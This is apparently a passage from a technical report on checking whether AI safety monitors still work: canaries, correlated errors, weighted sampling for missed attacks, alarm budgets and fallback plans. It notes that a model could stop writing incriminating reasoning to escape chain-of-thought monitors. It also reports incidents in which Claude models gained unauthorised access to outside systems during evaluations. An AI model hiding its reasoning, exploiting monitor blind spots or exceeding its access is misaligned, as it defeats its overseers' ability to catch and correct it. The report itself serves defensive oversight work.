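| Study | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| SynthAVE | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, one type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Gorbett and colleagues' probes judged whether statements were true. For these probes, the lower correlation reduced shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false statements. With another type of probe, shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so which pair is chosen matters far more than whether its members come from different families.

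The correlation between the same two model families can also vary widely between sets of tasks. Claude and Gemini models were the most correlated pair in Kohli's study, at 0.60, but *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.12 between them across 62 tasks.

Different training data may help too. When Gorbett and colleagues trained the two probes in each pair on separate halves of the data, error correlation fell by 0.043 for one type of probe and didn't fall for the other. This is a weak test of diversity, because both halves came from the same datasets. Operators should at least avoid training one monitor on another's verdicts, because the new monitor would learn the other's mistakes too.

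The argument for comparing monitors that read different inputs is stronger, but there is less direct evidence for it. If a model stops writing incriminating thoughts, a monitor that reads its chain of thought loses evidence, while one that reads only its actions does not. However, reading activations instead of text doesn't automatically make errors independent. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, errors had a correlation of 0.28 between two probes and 0.25 between two models' text answers. Neither figure measures how often a probe and a text monitor fail together.

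People may be the monitors that differ most from AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Human reviewers are too expensive to read much ordinary traffic, but they can judge a sample that contains many suspicious items.

Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to find some shared errors without labels. They give two models a pair of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". If both models accept both statements, they have made a shared error. After the researchers removed the models' bias towards answering "yes", this check found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in text answers, depending on the dataset. An operator could ask two LLM monitors whether a transcript is dangerous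 and, separately, whether it is harmless. This wouldn't catch two monitors that consistently call dangerous transcripts harmless, because each monitor's two answers would agree.

None of these studies measured how often deployed safety monitors miss the same attacks. Operators can measure this by running candidate monitors on labelled dangerous canaries and counting joint misses. For example, the current classifier might miss 150 of 500 canaries. If one candidate misses 125, including 100 that the classifier also misses, and another misses 175, but only 60 of those are among the classifier's misses, the less accurate candidate is the better addition. It catches 90 of the classifier's 150 misses, while the other catches 50. Similarly, when Li and colleagues built small panels of judges, replacing one or two of the most accurate models with lower-ranked but less redundant ones raised their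 measure of diversity by 25% to 56%, and the panels also became slightly more accurate.

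## Confirming an alarm and deciding what to do

An alarm from any of these checks can mean that the monitor has failed, that the traffic has changed harmlessly, or that the day's results were unlucky. The operator needs to find out which before refusing users' requests or paying for human labels. It makes sense to start with the explanations that take minutes to check.

### Triage in order of cost

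1. Rule out outages and invalid scores. Look at the coverage of each path and the share of invalid replies around the time of the alarm. This comes first because a missing or default score can set off nearly every other alarm: canaries appear to be missed, the score distribution moves and two monitors start to disagree.

2. Re-run the canaries, both the fixed ones and a fresh batch. If the fixed ones now get their old scores back, the fault was temporary, and the operator still has to find out how long it lasted.

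3. List everything that has changed since the last good test: the monitored model, the monitor's own model or prompt, the threshold, the surrounding software and the policy. If there are eight changes, undo half of them on a test system and re-run the canaries. If one change caused the fault, repeating this finds it in three rounds.

4. If the cause is still unclear, buy labels for live traffic.

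A second test with fresh canaries removes most false alarms. The daily test of 20 canaries described earlier gives about seven false alarms a year. If the monitor fails twice a year, only about two alarms in nine are real. Suppose the operator tests the monitor on 50 fresh canaries after each alarm and pursues the alarm only if the monitor catches 30 or fewer. A working monitor catches that few 2.3% of the time, so false alarms fall to about one in six years, and more than nine in ten of the remaining alarms are real. Re-running the same 20 canaries wouldn't filter out false alarms this way, because a monitor that always gives the same text the same score would miss the same ones again.

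The pattern of signals also narrows down the cause.

| Signals | Likely cause | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage falls on one path | Outage, time-outs or an exemption | Restore scoring, then re-scan the gap |
| Drift alarm, canaries normal | Harmless change in traffic, or attacks unlike the canaries | Read the most unusual items, then buy labels |
| Canaries fail, drift quiet | Failure limited to dangerous items, or out-of-date canary labels | Check the labels against the policy, then look for a change |
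| Canaries fail and scores drift just after a release | The release | Undo it |
| Fixed canaries pass, fresh ones fail | The monitor has memorised the old ones, or the new ones are harder | Compare old and new canaries of similar difficulty |
| Every fixed canary's score is 1 minus its old score | Reversed sign in the software | Correct that line of code |
| Two monitors disagree more, drift quiet | One of them has changed | Run the canaries through both |
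| All checks quiet, but a user reports a miss | A danger that the canaries don't cover | Write new canaries from the report |

An operator should expect a serious failure to produce the results in the third row, even though they look contradictory. At a base rate of 0.1%, dangerous items are too few to move a drift statistic, so a flat drift chart is no reason to dismiss failing canaries. The second row is the hardest to resolve without labels, because neither signal shows whether the new traffic contains attacks that the monitor misses.

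### Why random review can't confirm a failure

Misses are very rare among the items a monitor passed, so reading a random sample of those items is a poor way to look for them. In the running example, 1,000 random passed items contain about 0.3 misses if the monitor works and about one if it catches nothing. A reviewer who finds none has learned almost nothing, because that happens 74% of the time with the working monitor and 36% of the time with the useless one.

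Telling these two monitors apart takes about 10,000 labels. Detecting a fall in the true-positive rate from 70% to 35% takes about 20,000, which is more than 650 hours of reading at two minutes an item.

Large platforms have the same difficulty with rare violations. Meta says it can estimate only an upper limit on how common the least-viewed kinds are. Similarly, an operator who finds no misses in 1,000 randomly chosen passed items can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 0.3% of passed items are dangerous. That limit is three times the rate expected if the monitor caught nothing, so the sample can't show whether the monitor is working.

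### Sampling where misses are likely

Reviewers find more misses if they read more of the items that look suspicious. To keep the estimate honest, the operator divides the passed items into groups, called strata, samples at random within each and gives every labelled item a weight:

estimated misses = Σ (N_h / n_h) × d_h

where N_h is the number of items in stratum h, n_h is the number labelled and d_h is the number of those that turn out to be dangerous. If reviewers read one item in 50 from a stratum, each miss they find there counts as 50.

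The table divides the 989,310 passed items by the classifier's score and by the verdict of an independent LLM monitor with the same error rates. Scores follow the earlier bell curves, and "near" means within one standard deviation below the threshold.

| Score | LLM monitor | Items | Dangerous | Labels | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Flags | 990 | 165 | 200 | 4.95 |
| Near | Passes | 81,590 | 71 | 300 | 272 |
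| Low | Flags | 9,110 | 45 | 200 | 45.6 |
| Low | Passes | 897,620 | 19 | 300 | 2,992 |

With these 1,000 labels, the operator can expect to find about 35 dangerous items instead of 0.3. Without the weights, the operator would conclude that 3.5% of passed items are dangerous, more than a hundred times the true share.

The weighted estimate is unbiased, so it is right on average over many samples, but a single sample can be far off. A typical sample would have 33 dangerous items in the first stratum, one in the third and none in the others, giving an estimate of 209 misses when the true number is 300. If a reviewer finds one in the last stratum, the estimate rises by 2,992. The standard error is about 280, which is half that of a simple random sample but nearly as large as the true number of misses.

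Confirming a failure doesn't require the total, however. The operator can look only at dangerous items that the LLM monitor flags and ask what share the classifier also flagged:

estimated true-positive rate = A / (A + B)

A is the estimated number of dangerous items that both the classifier and the LLM monitor flagged, and B is the number that only the LLM monitor flagged. When the classifier works, A is 490 and B is 210, so A/(A + B) is 70%. If the classifier's true-positive rate halves, A is 245 and B is 455, so the ratio falls to 35%. Labelling 100 of the joint flags and the 400 items from the first and third strata gives a standard error of about five percentage points. Those 500 labels can therefore replace 20,000 random ones, and a change in the number of attacks doesn't affect the ratio.

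This estimate assumes that the two monitors make errors independently. If their errors had a correlation of 0.39, as Kohli measured between language models, the formula would give a catch rate of 82% for a classifier whose true rate is 70%. The operator should therefore compare the result with the same estimate from a period when the monitors were working properly. The estimate can't detect an attack that fools both monitors. Only the last stratum, which is thinly sampled, could reveal one.

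### How well this works in practice

Platforms have sampled this way for years. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes how YouTube used this method to estimate the share of videos that break its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pinterest system that has run daily for over a year. It picks items with a probability proportional to their views multiplied by a risk score, then weights each label by the inverse of that probability. In three policy areas, this selection raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

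Relying too heavily on the risk score widens the confidence interval. In Dobi and colleagues' simulation, using the score narrowed the interval by 46%, but using its fourth power made the interval almost three times as wide as with the score itself. This happened because the few violations with low scores got very large weights, like the items in the last row of the table above.

In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) combined strata with score-based sampling inside each one. For a digit classifier with a 1% error rate and a budget of 100 labels, this cut the mean squared error to about a ninth of that from random sampling. On breast cancer data, sampling by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but adding strata made it 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling. On a second set of digits,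 the combination did worse than sampling by score alone.

Even a well-designed sample can yield too few confirmed violations. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test of an automated scanner in which people reviewed up to 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. The researchers struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed violations, and their estimates of the scanner's sensitivity had wide confidence intervals.

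### Correcting machine labels with a few human ones

Machine labels are much cheaper than human ones but can be wrong in a consistent direction. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a small human-labelled sample to measure that error and subtract it:

estimated error rate = η × M_u + (H − η × M_h)

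M_u is the monitor's error rate on a large sample according to machine labels. H and M_h are its error rates on a small sample according to human labels and machine labels, respectively. η sets how much the estimate relies on the machine labels.

Suppose a monitor is wrong on 12% of 1,500 items according to machine labels. On another 100 items, it is wrong on 14% according to human labels and 10% according to machine labels. With η = 1, the estimate is 12% + (14% − 10%) = 16%. With η = 0, it is the human figure of 14%. If the machine labels usually match the human labels, the difference between them varies less than the human labels do, so the combined estimate is more precise than the human figure alone.

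The method tracks the average error rate since monitoring began. It raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on that average exceeds an upper bound on the original error rate by more than a tolerance. Like the sequential tests for drift, it limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, here to the sum of the error chances allowed for the two bounds. The limit holds however bad the machine labels are, provided the human-labelled items are a random sample.

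Zhang and colleagues tested it with one human label and 15 unlabelled items at each step. The table shows the step at which the true average error rate crossed the limit and the approximate step of each alarm.

| Task | Limit crossed | Human labels only | Human and machine labels | Machine labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly noisy photographs | 600 | 800 | 760 | No alarm |
| Harder questions to a language model | 280 | 530 | 500 | Not given |

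The machine labels therefore reduced the number of human labels needed by 30 to 40, or 5% to 6% of the total. A better labeller led to an earlier alarm. In the language-model task, with η adjusted automatically, the alarm came on average at step 450 with GPT-4.1 and step 509 with a small open model. These runs used a 25% limit on the total chance of a false alarm. That is high for an operator with several other checks, and a stricter limit would delay the alarm.

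Because the test uses the average over all past steps, a sudden failure after a year of good performance takes a long time to raise that average, so the operator should restart the test regularly. The method suits samples in which dangerous items are common, because random samples of ordinary traffic would contain hardly any misses.

Machine labels may add little once the sampling is good. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, showed that strata can make this kind of correction much more precise. But Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found that with ten score groups, the best fixed correction reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 5% beyond what the strata achieved. They recommend starting with strata sampled in proportion to their size and a weighted average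 of the human labels. For rare misses, though, proportional sampling would put over 90% of the labels in the last stratum of the earlier table, so an operator has good reason to depart from that advice.

Someone should check the labels that most affect a result before accepting it. When Pinterest's system raises an alert, the language model that labels its samples relabels the same items, and experts check the violations that most influence the estimate. When violations are rare, items falsely labeled as violations can easily outnumber real ones, so Dobi and colleagues treat sudden increases as suspect.

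### Setting an alarm budget

Even if each check has a low false-alarm rate, the false alarms add up across checks. The operator can decide how many false alarms the staff can properly investigate each year and divide that number among the checks.

| Check | Tests a year | False-alarm chance per test | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of ten paths, hourly | 87,600 | 0.001% | 0.9 |
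| 50 canaries, daily | 365 | 0.08% | 0.3 |
| Total canary results, weekly | 52 | 2% | 1.0 |
| Ten matched pairs, weekly | 52 | 0.16% | 0.1 |
| Drift on ten paths, daily | 3,650 | 0.1% | 3.7 |
| Comparison of two monitors, daily | 365 | 1% | 3.7 |
| All checks | about 92,000 | | about 10 |

The expected numbers add up this way even if the checks tend to fail together. With two real failures a year, about one alarm in six would be real. If every test used the usual 5% level instead, the same checks would produce about 4,600 false alarms a year, or 13 a day.

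Allowing fewer false alarms can also delay the detection of real failures. In the running example, each week of delay means 2,450 extra missed items if the true-positive rate has halved, or 4,900 if the monitor catches nothing. Making the last two checks in the table ten times stricter would avoid between six and seven false alarms a year. At half a day's work each, that saves a little over three days of work a year, which isn't worth it if one serious failure is detected a week later as a result.

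Some signals are too noisy to justify waking anyone. Pinterest's system pages an engineer only when a weekly average moves by more than the sample can reliably detect. For two separate weeks with independent daily errors of standard deviation σ, the smallest change that a 5% test detects 80% of the time is

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/7) × σ ≈ 1.5σ

If the number of false flags varies by 500 a day, this comes to 750 flags, more than the 700 dangerous items that a working monitor catches. The flag count should therefore be shown on a dashboard rather than used to trigger an alert.

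### What happens when there are too many alarms

Shankar and colleagues' interview study, *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), shows what engineers do without such a budget. Many of the engineers had put alerts on every input and output of their models. One said that about 90% of alerts needed no immediate action and that "you typically ignore most alerts". Others silenced them, which risks hiding a real drop in performance. One engineer said new colleagues had panicked on their first shift, so the team put two people on every shift, one to observe and ask questions. That engineer's company was also using a second model to filter out alerts that people often ignored.

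None of the interviewed engineers had found alert settings that caught real problems without too many false alarms. Label delays made this harder. One engineer got feedback at least two weeks late, and sometimes not at all. In the running example, two weeks at half the normal detection rate would mean 4,900 extra misses before the first useful label arrived. Another engineer had spent two to three years building a process for labelling live data.

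Many of the engineers interviewed dealt with slow drift by retraining often, sometimes daily or hourly, though none had a scientific way to choose the interval. Retraining often is riskier for a safety monitor, because the new training labels may come from the failing monitor's own flags. Several of the engineers had also accidentally swapped a classifier's labels, one of the few bugs they had in common.

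Recent studies suggest that monitoring tools still leave much of the work to people. *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a survey of 91 practitioners, mentions the extra work of learning, configuring and managing the tools. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 sources and found that software usually detects problems and sends alerts, while people do most of the investigation. Of the 78 sources that described an approach or tool, only nine evaluated it in live production and 45 gave no formal evaluation. An operator who buys a monitoring product should therefore test it with deliberate faults before relying on it.

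### The sepsis alert that a hospital switched off

In April 2020, the clinical AI committee at the University of Michigan's hospital switched off an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The alert came from a widely used model by the software company Epic Systems. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) explains that the pandemic had changed the hospital's patients and the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which caused false alerts.

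Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted sepsis alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. Between three weeks before the first COVID-19 case and three weeks after it, the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients fell by 35%.

These counts don't show whether the model had become less accurate. Wong and colleagues did not measure its accuracy, and they note that hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker. Even an accurate model would have flagged a larger share of them. Pausing the model could still be sensible, because the hospitals had designed their response to alerts around bacterial sepsis and the extra alerts took up nurses' time.

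The hospital noticed the problem because nurses complained about too many alerts. They would have had less reason to complain if the model had started missing sepsis instead. Doctors and nurses also kept looking for sepsis without the alert, whereas an AI monitor may be the only thing checking a conversation. An operator who switches off an AI monitor therefore needs another way to check conversations.

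### Choosing a response

The responses differ in how quickly they work and in what they leave unprotected.

| Response | Cost | Harm left open |
|---|---|---|
| Block the affected traffic | Immediate, but refuses every harmless request there | Earlier misses, and attackers who move to another path |
| Fall back to an older monitor | Small if it is still running | New attacks that the older monitor can't detect |
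| Re-set the threshold | Hours of work with stored prompts | Everything caused by a lost or reversed ranking |
| Refit the monitor | Days or weeks of labelling and testing | All misses until the new version is ready |
| Re-scan stored traffic | Computation and reviewers' time | Harm already done, and whatever the new scan misses |

Whether to block depends on how much more harm a miss does than a needless refusal. If the monitor's detection rate has halved, it lets through 650 dangerous items a day and about 989,000 harmless ones. Blocking everything is worthwhile only if one miss does more harm than about 1,500 needless refusals. That may be true of help with biological weapons but not of insults. Blocking only what an independent LLM monitor flags would stop 455 of the 650 dangerous items and refuse about 22 harmless items for each one stopped. If only one path or category has failed, the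 operator can block only that path or category.

An older monitor is useful as a fallback only if it still works. One engineer in Shankar and colleagues' study described switching to a backup model as long as its performance stayed within a set range. Checking this for a safety monitor means regularly running the canaries through the backup. An old probe may not work on the current version of the monitored model.

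If a monitor's scores have shifted but still rank dangerous items above safe ones, a new threshold fixes the problem, as it did in the tests after model updates. If the monitor has lost that ranking, lowering the threshold helps little, because it would have to flag 70% of all traffic to catch 70% of the dangerous items. The operator then needs to use a fallback or block traffic while refitting the monitor.

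### Keeping logs for a second look

None of the first four responses finds attacks that have already got through. To find those, the operator has to re-scan stored traffic with a working monitor, as Anthropic did after its eleven-month gap. The scan should go back to the last test that would have detected the failure, which may be much earlier than the last test the monitor passed. That means about a day of traffic if daily canaries cover the failure, or possibly half a year if only a six-monthly evaluation would have caught it.

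How long an operator stores its logs limits what it can learn. An operator that deletes logs after 30 days could have re-scanned only about a tenth of an eleven-month gap. The log should keep the text where contracts allow it, the versions of the model, the monitor and the policy, and the probability with which the operator sampled each labelled item. Without that probability, nobody can calculate the sampling weights later. Dobi and colleagues keep such records for every daily run, which lets them correct past estimates after finding a labelling error.

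A re-scan can only find incidents in the transcripts it covers. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases with help from an AI agent, but the search missed a set of transcripts from evaluations with internet access. Staff found that set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and it contained a fourth incident. Counting the transcripts on each path in the inventory would make such an omission easier to notice.

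### Who decides that the monitor is healthy

The team that built a monitor knows best how to repair it but is badly placed to judge whether it works. It probably chose canaries that reflect its own idea of an attack, so the tests and the monitor can miss the same attacks. It also has reasons to call an alarm false, since a real one means extra work and an awkward explanation.

A second team should therefore hold the reserve canaries, set the alarm levels and decide when to close an alarm. It also needs the authority to switch to a fallback without the first team's consent. Michigan's hospital had a similar division of responsibility. Epic built the model, and the hospital's own committee decided whether to keep using it.

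Separating the teams can also cause problems. Thirty of the sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed mention organisational or skill gaps, such as unclear responsibilities and isolated teams. If the second team only receives a weekly summary, or each team assumes that the other is handling an alarm, the two teams may oversee the monitor less well than a single owner would. Each alarm needs one named person to investigate it and another, from the second team, to approve the conclusion. The people who first noticed the problem should hear the outcome, as Finlayson and colleagues recommend for hospital staff, so that they keep reporting.
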